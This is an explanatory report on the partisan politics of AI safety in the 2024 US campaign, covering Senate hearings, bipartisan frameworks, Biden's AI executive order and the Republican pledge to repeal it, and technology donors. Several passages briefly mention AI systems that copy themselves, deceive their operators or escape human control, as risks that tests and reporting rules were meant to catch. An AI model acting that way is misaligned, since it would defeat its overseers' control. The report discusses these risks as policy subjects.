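# AI safety and party politics in the 2024 US presidential campaign

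## What partisan coding means, and where the parties stood on AI in 2023

In 2023, politicians of both American parties publicly expressed concern about artificial intelligence (AI), and senators of both parties supported plans to license the most powerful systems. The 2024 presidential campaign strained that agreement. The Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, some wealthy technology investors backed Donald Trump, and Democrats disagreed about how strict the rules should be. These disputes concerned AI safety, meaning work and rules intended to stop AI systems from causing serious harm, including loss of human control. Some observers feared that AI safety would become like climate change, where a person's opinion now indicates their party.

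Partisan coding is the process by which a position on an issue comes to signal which party a person belongs to. You can make a fair guess at how a neighbour votes if they argue for a carbon tax, but not if they complain about potholes. Coding usually starts with party cues, which are signals from a party or its leaders to supporters about where their side stands. Platform planks and lines that the nominee repeats at rallies are both party cues. A lone senator's opinion is a much weaker cue, since supporters cannot tell whether the party stands behind it.

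Researchers can look for the effect on voters by measuring the party gap, the difference in percentage points between Republicans and Democrats on the same survey question. If 70 per cent of Democrats and 45 per cent of Republicans favour a rule, the party gap is 25 points. The party gap differs from salience, which is how much weight people give an issue when they vote, legislate or set priorities, whichever side they take.

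Climate change shows why partisan coding and attention to an issue need to be measured separately. In 2008 John McCain, the Republican nominee, ran on a plan to cap carbon emissions and let firms trade the permits. Eight years later Trump ran against the Paris climate agreement and won. The issue became partisan over that time but stayed on the political agenda. In 2019 Democratic presidential candidates spent seven hours in one day answering questions about it on CNN, and in 2022 Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which included the largest climate spending in the country's history, without one Republican vote. The parties moved apart while the issue came to matter more, at least to Democrats. Republicans and Democrats can also give pollsters different answers about an issue that neither group considers when voting. So a wider party gap on AI would not be evidence of less attention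 to it, or vice versa.

### What people meant by "AI safety"

The term "AI safety" also had no single meaning. Speakers in 2024 used it for catastrophic risk, which is the possibility that advanced AI causes mass casualties or escapes human control, but also for biased hiring software, deepfakes (fabricated images or recordings of real people) and job losses. These harms have different victims and call for different remedies, so a politician could be for or against "AI safety" without making clear what he supported or opposed.

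The confusion was already present on 16 May 2023, when a Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, six months after the company released the chatbot ChatGPT. The Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), records the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, reading out an old statement of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman may have had the effect on jobs in mind, and Altman replied about jobs. Another witness, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, said he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never told the senators what was. When pressed, Altman said in general terms that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world". Marcus later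 told the senators that "AI safety" was a complicated term in his field because it covered both short-term and long-term problems.

Some politicians objected to separating the two. Brookings, a Washington research institute, noted in a mid-2024 overview that Vice President Kamala Harris had rejected a narrow focus on existential risk before the British AI safety summit of November 2023. She said harms to people's rights and well-being "also feel existential" to those who suffer them. The overview also included a forecast that a second Trump administration would keep addressing extreme harms, such as those involving biotechnology, but focus less on civil rights. If that forecast had proved exactly right, AI bias would have become a partisan subject while catastrophic AI risk would not, and a survey question about "AI safety" in general could not have been used to detect the difference.

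### Two Republicans and an agency

At the May hearing, senators from both parties competed to propose rules for AI, and Altman asked for rules himself. He wanted a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. He also wanted safety tests before release, including one of whether a model can copy itself and escape its developer's control, and audits by independent experts. He was answering John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, who had asked the witnesses to assume that Congress might do damage by regulating AI without understanding it, and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everyone.

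Lindsey Graham, a Republican from South Carolina, argued hardest for the agency. He pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence from a federal commission, and he thought AI needed something similar. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, said she preferred rules for particular uses of AI to an agency for the technology as a whole. Graham told her he could not understand how she could say that. Peter Welch, a Democrat from Vermont, agreed with Graham.

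Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who led the subcommittee's minority, objected that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they are supposed to regulate. This is called regulatory capture, in which an industry or its largest firms shape the rules for their own benefit. Hawley instead wanted Congress to create a federal right of action, so that anyone harmed by AI could sue the company. Marcus also warned of capture, although he supported an agency, and Blumenthal said that the companies' scientists would outmaneuver any regulator that lacked money and expertise. The sharpest disagreement at the hearing about how to regulate AI was between two Republicans who both wanted to constrain the companies.

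Most of the questions at the hearing were about issues other than catastrophic risk. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, asked about songwriters' copyright. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was worried about false information on polling places, and Hawley spent most of his first round on the manipulation of voters and of people's attention. Towards the end, Marcus observed that they had hardly talked about long-term risk. Altman agreed that they had spent most of the time on current risks and thought this appropriate, though he asked the senators to make time for the problems of more capable systems. The hearing is good evidence that both parties were open to regulating AI in 2023, but weaker evidence that either had a position on catastrophic AI risk from which it could later retreat.

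Four months later, on 8 September 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley announced a joint plan, and Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed bill by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). The one-page text, published by the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, combined the two remedies from the hearing. Companies building sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, would have to register with an independent oversight body, as would companies whose models served high-risk purposes such as facial recognition. To get a licence, they would need programmes for managing risk, testing before release, governing data and reporting incidents. The body could audit them, and its staff would be subject to strict conflict-of-interest rules, a provision aimed at Hawley's fear of regulatory capture. Victims could also sue AI companies,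 as Hawley wanted, and Congress would make clear that Section 230, which shields internet platforms from liability for what their users post, did not protect AI.

The rest of the page dealt with export controls against China and Russia, disclosure of training data, labels on deepfakes, a right to human review of important decisions, and limits on generative AI for children. It did not mention mass-casualty weapons or loss of control. A licensing body of that kind could have dealt with catastrophic AI risk, but the two senators named harms that voters could already see: sexual deepfakes, child abuse material, and election interference. Their partnership outlasted the campaign. In the following Congress, Senator Josh Hawley's office announced another bill with Blumenthal, on personal data and the use of copyrighted work to train AI.

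### The closed forums and the letter on extreme risks

Meanwhile the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer of New York, had set up a separate process, which he ran with another Democrat, Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. Between September and December 2023 the four held nine closed-door "AI Insight Forums". Other senators could attend, but only the four leaders could ask questions, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Working Group's AI Policy Roadmap Calls for $32B Funding Boost*. The Office of Senator Chuck Schumer's *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists both the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and the director of the AFL-CIO union federation's technology institute as participants.

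Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* records that the eighth of the nine forums, on 6 December, was about "doomsday scenarios" and the ninth, held the same day, was about national security. A separate session on catastrophic AI risk was a fair amount of attention for a subject that had been on the fringe of politics a year before. But the meeting was closed, so it sent almost no party cues. Voters did not see Rounds and Young listening to warnings about doomsday, and no senator had to take a side.

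The most direct proposal came from four other senators, who wrote to Schumer's group on 16 April 2024, while it was still drafting its conclusions. They were two Republicans, Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, one Democrat, Jack Reed of Rhode Island, and Angus King of Maine, an independent who sits with the Democrats. Their letter, published by the Office of Senator Jack Reed (2024), separated the risks, which most speakers at the time did not do. The senators said that disinformation, fraud, bias, and threats to privacy, elections and jobs deserved solutions, but they confined their own plan to four "extreme risks", namely the use of AI to develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons.

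The plan would apply only to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train and were either general-purpose or intended for sensitive work such as bioengineering. Firms that sold or rented out computing power on that scale would report large purchases and check who their customers were. A developer would notify the overseer before training began, build in safeguards against the four risks, and protect the model from theft. It would also need a licence before releasing the model, and the overseer could consider only those four risks when deciding whether to grant one. Licences would come in tiers, so a low-risk model might be free for anyone to download, while a riskier one might be open only to vetted customers. The senators did not settle on an overseer, but suggested an interagency committee, the Department of Commerce, the Department of Energy or a new agency.

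The threshold of 10²⁶ operations came from Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, which the senators cited with approval for its attention to catastrophic risk. Two Republicans were proposing to make part of Biden's policy permanent, and stricter, three months before their party's platform promised to repeal the order. They defended the idea in terms of national security. In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, published by Senator Jack Reed's office, Moran speaks of keeping a competitive edge over adversaries and Romney of not hampering American innovation. Nothing in those statements marked support for licensing AI as a Democratic position.

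The plan covered people misusing AI but not AI acting outside human control. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that has long warned of human extinction from AI, pointed this out in its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024). It praised the senators and asked them to add the danger that highly capable systems could cause a catastrophe even when used by well-meaning people. The catastrophic AI risk with the clearest Republican support was therefore misuse, the one closest to a traditional security threat.

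Schumer's group published its conclusions on 15 May 2024 in a 31-page "roadmap". Its main recommendation was spending. The four senators called for at least $32 billion for AI innovation outside defence and proposed few specific regulations, according to The Hill's *Schumer releases long-awaited AI roadmap*. KUOW's *Bipartisan group of senators unveil plan to tackle artificial intelligence* reports that the roadmap listed "potential long-term risk scenarios" alongside bias, jobs and deepfakes. The licensing plan had made little visible difference. Romney complained that the government had still done nothing to restrict the actions that might lead to existential harm, and Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024) described him as one of "a handful of lawmakers" who meant to press the point. He and his co-signatories, joined by the Democrat Maggie Hassan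 of New Hampshire, later turned their framework into a bill. It settled who the overseer would be, a safety review office inside the Department of Commerce, according to the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*.

### Two claims about the campaign

In mid-2024, Brookings saw "general convergence" on the importance of catastrophic risks from the most advanced systems, even though Republican leaders widely opposed what they considered Biden's overreach. That seems right as a description of what politicians were saying. But a senator risks little by signing a framework, because nobody has to vote on it as they would on a bill, and in 2023 neither party's leaders had told their supporters what to think about AI. Some of this agreement may have existed only because politicians had not yet had to take sides.

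Friendly statements are also not always evidence of agreement between parties. *The Need for AI Safety Has Bipartisan Consensus at the Highest Ranks*, published by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy on 1 October 2024, cited two people: President Biden, who had spoken about AI at the United Nations, and Ivanka Trump, who had shared an essay on the coming of superintelligence. Ivanka Trump held no office and was not speaking for her father's campaign, so her post was not a party cue. The Republican platform had already given a party cue in the opposite direction.

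Two claims about the campaign need testing against this starting point. The first is that the campaign made AI safety a partisan marker. If it did, the party gap should have widened on poll questions asked in the same words before and after, and legislators should have begun to split by party when they voted on AI. The second is that partisan coding lowered the salience of AI risk. This is harder to establish because it requires showing both that attention fell and that partisan coding caused the fall. Voters and officials might have thought less about AI risk after 2024 only because prices or immigration crowded it out. They might also have thought about it more, as happened with climate change.

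## The Republican pledge to repeal Biden's AI order

Biden's Executive Order 14110 covered safety risks such as biological weapons and models that deceive their operators, but also biased hiring software, workplace surveillance and the government's own use of AI. Trump promised to cancel the order less than five weeks after Biden signed it, and the Republican Party adopted the promise in July 2024. Republicans said very little about which parts of the order they objected to, so it is hard to tell whether the pledge was a rejection of AI safety.

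### What the order required

The order's main demand on AI developers, in section 4.2, relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Biden instructed the Secretary of Commerce to require regular reports from any company that was building, or intended to build, a "dual-use foundation model". The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines this as a large, general-purpose model that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Such a model might help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automate powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". The order therefore covered loss of control, which MIRI later found missing from the plan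 of Romney and his fellow senators.

A company had to tell the government about its training plans, its protection of the model's weights (the numerical parameters a thief would need to copy the model), and the results of its red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. The order directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidance for these tests. Until NIST had done so, the order did not require companies to run any tests, but they had to report the results of any they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software "to influence real or virtual events", and whether a model could copy or spread itself.

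Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report where the clusters were and how powerful they were. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the 10²⁶ threshold in about twelve days. Section 4.2 gave Commerce no power to license a model or stop its release, so it was milder than the licensing plans that Republican senators Hawley, Graham and Romney had supported.

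Most of the remaining sections gave instructions to federal agencies. The Secretary of Labor had to write principles for employers on job losses and worker monitoring. Under the heading "Advancing Equity and Civil Rights", the order directed the Attorney General to coordinate enforcement against discrimination by automated systems, and called for guidance on hiring by federal contractors and on tenant screening. Each agency had to appoint a chief AI officer and, wherever its use of AI affected people's rights or safety, follow minimum practices such as "assessing and mitigating disparate impacts and algorithmic discrimination". Most of the order's text dealt with matters like these, and Fortune described the order as mostly directed at safeguarding the government's own use of AI and setting standards.

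The safety rules and the equity rules overlapped slightly. The order's definition of red-teaming gave "harmful or discriminatory outputs" as examples of the flaws that testers should look for, so NIST's guidance could have brought tests for bias into the companies' reports. Conservatives who suspected that "safety testing" would become a way of checking models for progressive opinions could at least point to that phrase. But discrimination was not on the interim list of test subjects or among the three dangers in the definition of a dual-use model.

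### From Cedar Rapids to the platform

Trump made his pledge on 2 December 2023 in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, in a speech that the local reporter Tom Barton called a "meandering address" (*Trump jump-starts Iowa caucus turnout effort, blasts Biden in Cedar Rapids*, 2023). He first claimed that Biden's Homeland Security Secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, had "even admitted" that week that the government was turning AI against Americans for their political speech. He then promised to "cancel" the order and to ban "the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens" on his first day in office, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI*.

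The conservative site The Post Millennial quoted the passage at greatest length, in *Trump vows to protect free speech by revoking Biden's executive order*, but produced no evidence that Mayorkas had admitted this. The Mayorkas remarks it printed were about managing the risks of AI and using it responsibly. Neither outlet reports Trump mentioning safety tests, weapons or computing thresholds. The order had little to do with the censorship he described. Defense One's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI-safety order* (2024) points out that it did not deal with social media moderation, apart from a push for watermarks and standards for AI-generated content. Republicans had been arguing for some time about federal officials who contacted social media companies over disinformation. Trump linked the order to that dispute, so people who cheered the pledge in Cedar Rapids were presumably cheering for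 free speech.

The Republican National Committee's executive committee approved the party platform on 8 July 2024, and convention delegates adopted it on 15 July, according to Ballotpedia's *The Republican Party Platform, 2024*. (TIME's report on the AI plank misdates the adoption to June.) The Christian Science Monitor's *For the first time in 40 years, Republicans drop national abortion ban* reports that Trump had imposed his own priorities on the platform committee. The document was 16 pages long, compared with 66 in 2016. Marjorie Hershey, a political scientist at Indiana University, called the new platform "a series of outtakes from Trump's rally speeches" in The Christian Science Monitor's *New GOP platform reflects Trump's dramatic reshaping of the party*.

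The AI plank in the platform of the Republican Party (2024) is two sentences long. Republicans promised to repeal Biden's order, which they called dangerous, because they said it held back innovation and forced "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI developers. What they wanted instead was "AI Development rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The plank appears in the chapter on building "the greatest economy in history", under the heading "Champion Innovation", between a paragraph on cryptocurrency and one on space. None of the twenty numbered promises at the front of the platform mentions AI.

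Hershey's description only partly fits the plank. In Iowa, the complaint had been about censorship. The July plank put harm to innovation first and mentioned free speech in the sentence about what Republicans would do instead. Some technology investors had campaigned against the order in the months between, which may explain the change.

The wording joins two complaints with different targets. "Radical Leftwing ideas" is a hostile but recognisable description of the order's section on equity and civil rights, but it fits poorly with a duty to tell the Commerce Department whether a model can copy itself. Republicans applied the phrase to the whole order and promised to repeal all of it, so a supporter who wanted to be rid of the equity provisions had to give up the safety reports too. A president can amend an executive order as easily as revoke one, so the party could have promised to remove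 the equity provisions in section 7 and keep the reporting duties in section 4.2. The Republican National Committee gave Defense One no further explanation of the plank, and the Trump campaign did not answer questions about it from Defense One, TIME or Fortune.

Republican voters supported some parts of the order more than others. Defense One cites an Ipsos poll from late 2023 in which more than 70 per cent of both Democrats and Republicans supported many of the order's measures, including the development of tests and standards for safe AI. Only 39 per cent of Republicans supported another of its aims, making it easier for highly skilled immigrants to come to the United States, and they were also less supportive of its policies on criminal justice and health care. This is roughly what one would expect if Republicans objected to the order's social policy and not its safety policy.

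Defenders of the order did little to separate its security measures from its civil rights measures. David Brody, of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, warned that without it agencies would not know whether their systems were deciding "based on race or sex". Brian Chen, of the research group Data & Society, spoke of harm to people in workplaces, schools and the housing market. Ami Fields-Meyer, who had worked on the order in the White House, told TIME that Trump's message on AI was "You're on your own", meaning that people would lose protection from biased decisions. He also defended the order on security grounds, saying everyone should worry if the campaign considered national security safeguards to be "radical liberal ideas". Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, discussed only security, which he called a bipartisan issue. A Republican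 who read all four could reasonably have concluded that the order was at least partly a civil rights measure.

### The arguments for repeal

The plank was crude, but opponents of the order had serious arguments, one of them legal. Congress passed the Defense Production Act to let presidents secure what the country needs for its defence, and Biden was using it to collect continuing reports on commercial software. The order treated the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI" as a defence matter, and by that reasoning it is not obvious which important products would fall outside the act. Defense One reported that some Republicans and technology companies were trying to stop this use of the law.

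Biden's side could answer that the reports concerned weapons, cyberattacks and the theft of models, which are defence matters by any definition, and that the government asked only for information. I think this is a better defence of the particular rule than of the principle behind it, and the legal objection still has some force. But the objection is to the source of the power, so someone who accepts it can still want Congress to impose the same duty by statute, as Romney and Moran did, though the platform proposed no statute.

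Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, objected to how Biden had acted. The White House "should not have tried to make AI laws by executive decree", he said in the institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*. He told Defense One that the order "quickly politicized this issue" and derailed bipartisan progress towards a law. On this account, Biden first made AI safety a partisan issue, and the Republican plank was a predictable reaction.

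Events in the following months only partly support Thierer. Romney and Moran probably would not have built on the order in April 2024 if it had already made the subject toxic in their party. It is also unclear whether Congress was about to legislate. Divyansh Kaushik of American Policy Ventures thought the order had support in both parties and expected many critics to agree with it once they looked at the details. Trump had also signed executive orders on AI as president, in 2019 and again in his last weeks in office, and Fortune notes that Biden kept those policies. So Republicans had no general objection to presidents making AI policy by order. But Thierer is right that using an executive order mattered, because Republicans could campaign against an order with Biden's name on it more easily than against a law that Hawley had helped to write.

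An executive order is also easy to undo. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*.

The order's section on federal agencies supports a stronger free-speech objection than the weak one Trump made in Iowa. It told the White House budget office to recommend safeguards against "discriminatory, misleading, inflammatory, unsafe, or deceptive outputs" from generative AI that agencies use. Somebody has to decide what is misleading or inflammatory, and conservatives had reason to doubt that they would like the decisions. The provision applied to the government's own systems, not to what citizens could write, and the order elsewhere lists the "chilling of First Amendment rights" among the dangers of misused data. Still, a company that wants federal contracts may well adjust the model it sells to everyone else.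 After the election, Thierer expected Republicans to resist what they called "woke AI", according to The Washington Times (2024). By contrast, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told TIME that the phrase "human flourishing" was a subtle but pernicious departure from the established language of human rights and civil liberties.

The platform put the argument about innovation first. Carl Szabo of NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, told TIME that the order made officials create "new, complex burdens on small businesses and innovators" when they could have enforced existing rules. He said this over-regulation risked handing America's lead to China. His point about small businesses does not apply to section 4.2, because no small business trains a model with 10²⁶ operations. An unnamed source at another trade association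 thought repeal would change little apart from ending the reports under the Defense Production Act, because many of the order's deadlines had already passed.

Opponents had a stronger case when they worried about what would come next. The Trump administration later wrote in a strategy document, archived as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), that the Biden order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". That is milder than Republicans' earlier claim that the policy was dangerous, but it is about right. Kaushik defended the reports to Defense One by saying the government needed the information for "the next steps of designing good regulation". A supporter and the opponents therefore agreed that the reports were a first step toward regulation, but disagreed about whether the government should go further.

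### The draft replacement

A week after the platform vote, The Washington Post's *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch 'Manhattan Projects' for Defense* (2024) reported that Trump's allies were circulating a draft of a possible replacement for the order. The draft, which had a section called "Make America First in AI", proposed "Manhattan Projects" to develop military technology, an immediate review of "unnecessary and burdensome regulations", and "industry-led" agencies to evaluate AI models and secure systems against foreign adversaries.

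The draft was an early version of the deregulatory position, which holds that government should remove or block rules on AI development so that American firms can move faster. It would have kept model evaluations but let the industry lead them, whereas Biden's order had companies report to the Commerce Department. Anyone who expects firms to go easy on their own products will think that a large concession, and it would have suited the investors then moving towards Trump. But people who regarded the dangers of AI as a left-wing invention would have had no reason to keep evaluations at all.

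It is unclear how closely the draft reflected the campaign's plans. A person familiar with the effort told the Post that employees of the America First Policy Institute, a nonprofit led by former Trump officials, had taken part. The institute replied that the document was not its "official position" and that it received thousands of policy ideas. The campaign sent the Post a link to an old statement that no policy was official unless it came from Trump or an authorised member of his staff. *An America First Federal AI Framework*, written later by the institute's Mahmood and Burtell, lists the revocation of Biden's "burdensome" order among Trump's achievements. In July 2024, though, the party had committed itself only to the two sentences in its platform.

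### Whether catastrophic-risk policy was the target

Neither Trump's remarks in Iowa nor the Republican platform mentioned the risk that AI could help someone make a biological weapon or could escape human control, so the pledge can't be read simply as an attempt to abolish the government's work on catastrophic AI risk. Nor can it be explained simply as an attack on the equity provisions that hit the safety rules by accident. The complaint about innovation fits section 4.2 better than any other part of the order, because that section placed continuing duties on the companies building the largest models. Some people with access to Trump knew this. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had criticised the section's computing threshold, and his business partner Ben Horowitz said, according to Fortune, that the two of them had discussed the repeal proposals with Trump at a dinner.

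Republicans probably did mean to remove the reporting rule because it burdened developers, and their pledge probably affected catastrophic AI risk only because the rule happened to be the government's main tool for addressing it. The practical loss may have been small at first. TIME noted that most of the leading companies had promised at a summit in Seoul that May to share safety information with governments voluntarily. In office, Trump eventually treated the two subjects separately, with an order against ideological bias in the government's AI in July 2025 and another on the security of advanced AI in June 2026, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). That is some evidence that Republican thinking did not require linking the two, although AI had changed a good deal in the two years since the platform.

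The plank was a clear party cue but not a prominent one. Lobbyists, officials and members of Congress could not miss it, and they learned from it that the party's nominee considered the country's main AI safety policy left-wing. Ordinary supporters had to turn to the third chapter of the platform to find it. In his 92-minute speech accepting the nomination, Trump mentioned AI once, as a reason to generate more electricity.

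## Technology donors, Elon Musk and the Trump campaign

Andreessen and Horowitz, who discussed the repeal of Biden's order with Trump over dinner, belonged to what commentators soon called the tech right, a group of technology investors and founders who supported Trump in 2024 and favoured light regulation of AI. They gave him money and publicity, and some later worked in his government. They probably did not buy his AI policy, since Trump promised to cancel the order before most of them backed him, and many had bigger complaints than AI. Elon Musk, who spent the most, had been warning for years that AI could destroy humanity.

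### Who gave what

On 6 June 2024 the venture capitalists David Sacks and Chamath Palihapitiya, co-hosts of the podcast *All-In*, held a fundraiser for Trump at Sacks's house in San Francisco. About 80 people came, and tickets cost up to $300,000, or $500,000 for a couple, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, more support for Trump is trickling in* (2024). The guests included executives of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, the twins Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss, who run another exchange, and some leaders of AI companies. Harmeet Dhillon, a lawyer who spoke for the campaign, said the evening raised $12 million. Trump talked for about an hour, and AI came up along with cryptocurrency, deepfakes of him, the border and transgender athletes.

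Neither host was a longtime Trump supporter, and they had earlier held fundraisers for Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who was running as an independent, and for Vivek Ramaswamy, one of Trump's Republican rivals. Fortune reported that Trump went on a podcast with venture capitalists later in June and adopted their view that leading the world in AI would require huge amounts of electricity. He repeated the point in his convention speech.

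The fundraiser drew attention because the industry strongly favoured Biden. People in communications and electronics, a category that includes technology companies, had given $18.1 million to Biden and groups supporting him, and $1.4 million to Trump and groups supporting him. OpenSecrets, which tracks political money, calculated these totals from data that the Federal Election Commission (FEC) released in May. The Los Angeles Times found in FEC records that only about 3 per cent of Silicon Valley donors who had given to a Democratic nominee in 2016 or 2020 gave to Trump in the following election.

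Trump's largest technology donations came after those figures. The Winklevoss twins made maximum donations of $844,600 to his committees, according to Fortune (2024). Andreessen gave at least $4.5 million to super PACs supporting Trump, according to The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. On the other side, the group VCs for Kamala had raised about $176,000 by early August, Fortune (2024) reported.

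Musk spent far more than all of this. FEC filings put his spending above $250 million, more than fifty times the sum reported for Andreessen. Most of it went through America PAC, a super PAC he had set up. The technology industry's total support for Trump is therefore a poor guide to how much money backed AI deregulation, since most of it came from a man who wanted AI regulated.

### What the investors wanted

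On 5 July Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), in *The Little Tech Agenda*, set out their complaints against the government. Their venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in startups, which they call "Little Tech" to distinguish them from the dominant companies. They accused the government of six things:

- using investigations and threats to hobble the blockchain industry
- preparing to do the same to AI
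- pressing banks to drop startups it disliked
- blocking large companies from buying startups
- favouring established suppliers in defence and intelligence
- proposing a tax on unrealised capital gains, meaning the rise in value of assets their owner has not sold

That list has one sentence on AI. The essay does not mention Biden's AI order, safety tests or any catastrophic risk, and it does not endorse Trump. Andreessen and Horowitz promised to support or oppose politicians "regardless of party", and they asked for more high-skilled immigration, a policy not usually associated with Trump.

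Eleven days later they endorsed Trump on their podcast, in the episode Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), *Trump Vs. Biden*. Fortune (2024) lists their three main reasons as taxes, AI and cryptocurrency. The Treasury had proposed taxing unrealised gains at 25 per cent a year for people worth more than $100 million, which Andreessen called "the final straw". He argued that a founder whose company had risen in value on paper would have to sell part of it to pay the tax, and that venture capital would end. He also described the Securities and Exchange Commission's treatment of cryptocurrency firms as a "brutal assault" on a young industry.

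The firm's political donations had more to do with cryptocurrency than with AI. *The "Little Tech Agenda" is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*, a hostile commentary by Karpf (2024), puts its gifts to political committees at nearly $50 million since December 2023, most of it to Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main committee. Puck's *Marc Andreessen Eats Washington* reports that in the second half of 2023 Andreessen, Horowitz and their partner Chris Dixon gave the personal maximum to several Democrats who supported cryptocurrency, including Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York. They also hosted a fundraiser for Tom Emmer, a senior House Republican. Even after Biden had begun to regulate AI, they were evidently still willing to work with Democrats who agreed with them about cryptocurrency. The large political committees devoted to AI came later, for the 2026 elections.

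Merger policy affected the investors directly, because a venture fund makes much of its money when a bigger company buys one of its startups. The Republican ticket was not clearly better for them on this issue. On 15 July, Trump announced Senator J. D. Vance of Ohio as his running mate. Vance had been a venture capitalist and had attended the fundraiser at Sacks's house. But Jon Askonas, a political scientist who is well connected among Washington conservatives, said Vance was also probably the Republican senator friendliest to Lina Khan, the Biden appointee whose Federal Trade Commission had challenged many mergers. Askonas was speaking to Lee in December 2024, in *Jon Askonas on AI policy in the Trump era*.

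Vance was closer to the investors on AI, and already believed much of what Andreessen and Horowitz were saying when Trump chose him. At a Senate hearing in July he acknowledged some harmful uses but warned that worry about them was producing "preemptive overregulation attempts" that would entrench the largest companies. He also favoured open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify, partly as a remedy for political bias in AI systems. Andreessen and Horowitz did not discuss him in the endorsement podcast, and it is hard to know whether his selection won over any donor.

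Some of the investors' estrangement from the Democrats long predated any AI policy. Andreessen had endorsed Hillary Clinton in 2016, and he told The Free Press, in which he is a small investor, that he then spent about six years rebuilding his view of politics. He believed the technology industry had an unwritten deal with the Democrats. Dean Ball, who interviewed Askonas with Lee, summarised it as a deal in which the industry paid for much of the party's agenda and the party left the industry alone.

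Askonas thought the alliance had broken down for three reasons, none of which depended on ChatGPT or the Biden order. By the mid-2010s investors had exhausted the easy profits in business software and moved into industries that government already regulated heavily. Democrats had begun to include technology billionaires in their criticism of the rich. And after Trump's first victory and the Brexit vote, politicians, academics and journalists became suspicious of social media companies and tried to make them behave in politically useful ways.

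Wounded pride also played a part. In the podcast passages quoted in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, Horowitz complained that the two had tried and failed to see Biden and had asked the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission for a meeting at least half a dozen times. Trump had a three-hour dinner with them. When Jason Calacanis, another host of *All-In*, was later asked why investors had been so upset with Biden, who had not raised their taxes, he answered, "Because Biden didn't return their calls." Techdirt concludes that policy was never the real motive. That goes too far, since people usually ask for meetings because they want something, but access clearly mattered to these investors.

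AI therefore explains a small part of why these investors moved to Trump. Even without the Biden order, they would have had the tax proposal, the cryptocurrency cases and the merger policy as reasons, and Andreessen said the tax proposal was the deciding factor for him. AI explains more of what they asked of Trump once they supported him. Few of his voters shared their views on AI regulation. *What voters want on AI from Trump* (Robertson, 2024) reported an online poll of nearly 1,000 people in which only 3 per cent of Trump voters wanted to remove all regulation of AI.

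### The meetings with Biden's officials

Andreessen's strongest charge concerned private meetings with the Biden administration. He said an official told him and Horowitz that the government had classified entire areas of physics in the nuclear era and could do the same to any mathematics behind AI that it thought was "leading in a bad direction". Horowitz said they had met White House chief of staff Jeff Zients, national security adviser Jake Sullivan and commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, but he did not say which of them, if any, made these remarks. Andreessen said he could not tolerate the possibility of linear algebra becoming a state secret. He also thought the administration was creating an "OPEC of AI", a cartel of a few big companies.

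Andreessen told the story more forcefully after the election. On Joe Rogan's podcast, he said the meetings with Biden administration officials took place in the spring of 2024 and were the most alarming he had ever attended. The officials told him not to bother funding AI startups because they could not succeed, according to the excerpt in Grabien's *Marc Andreessen on How the Biden Administration Wanted To Control AI*. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy site, quotes another version, in which officials said AI would be "a game of two or three big companies working closely with the government". In his July account, the tax had been the final straw, but by the winter the AI meetings had become a much larger part of his explanation.

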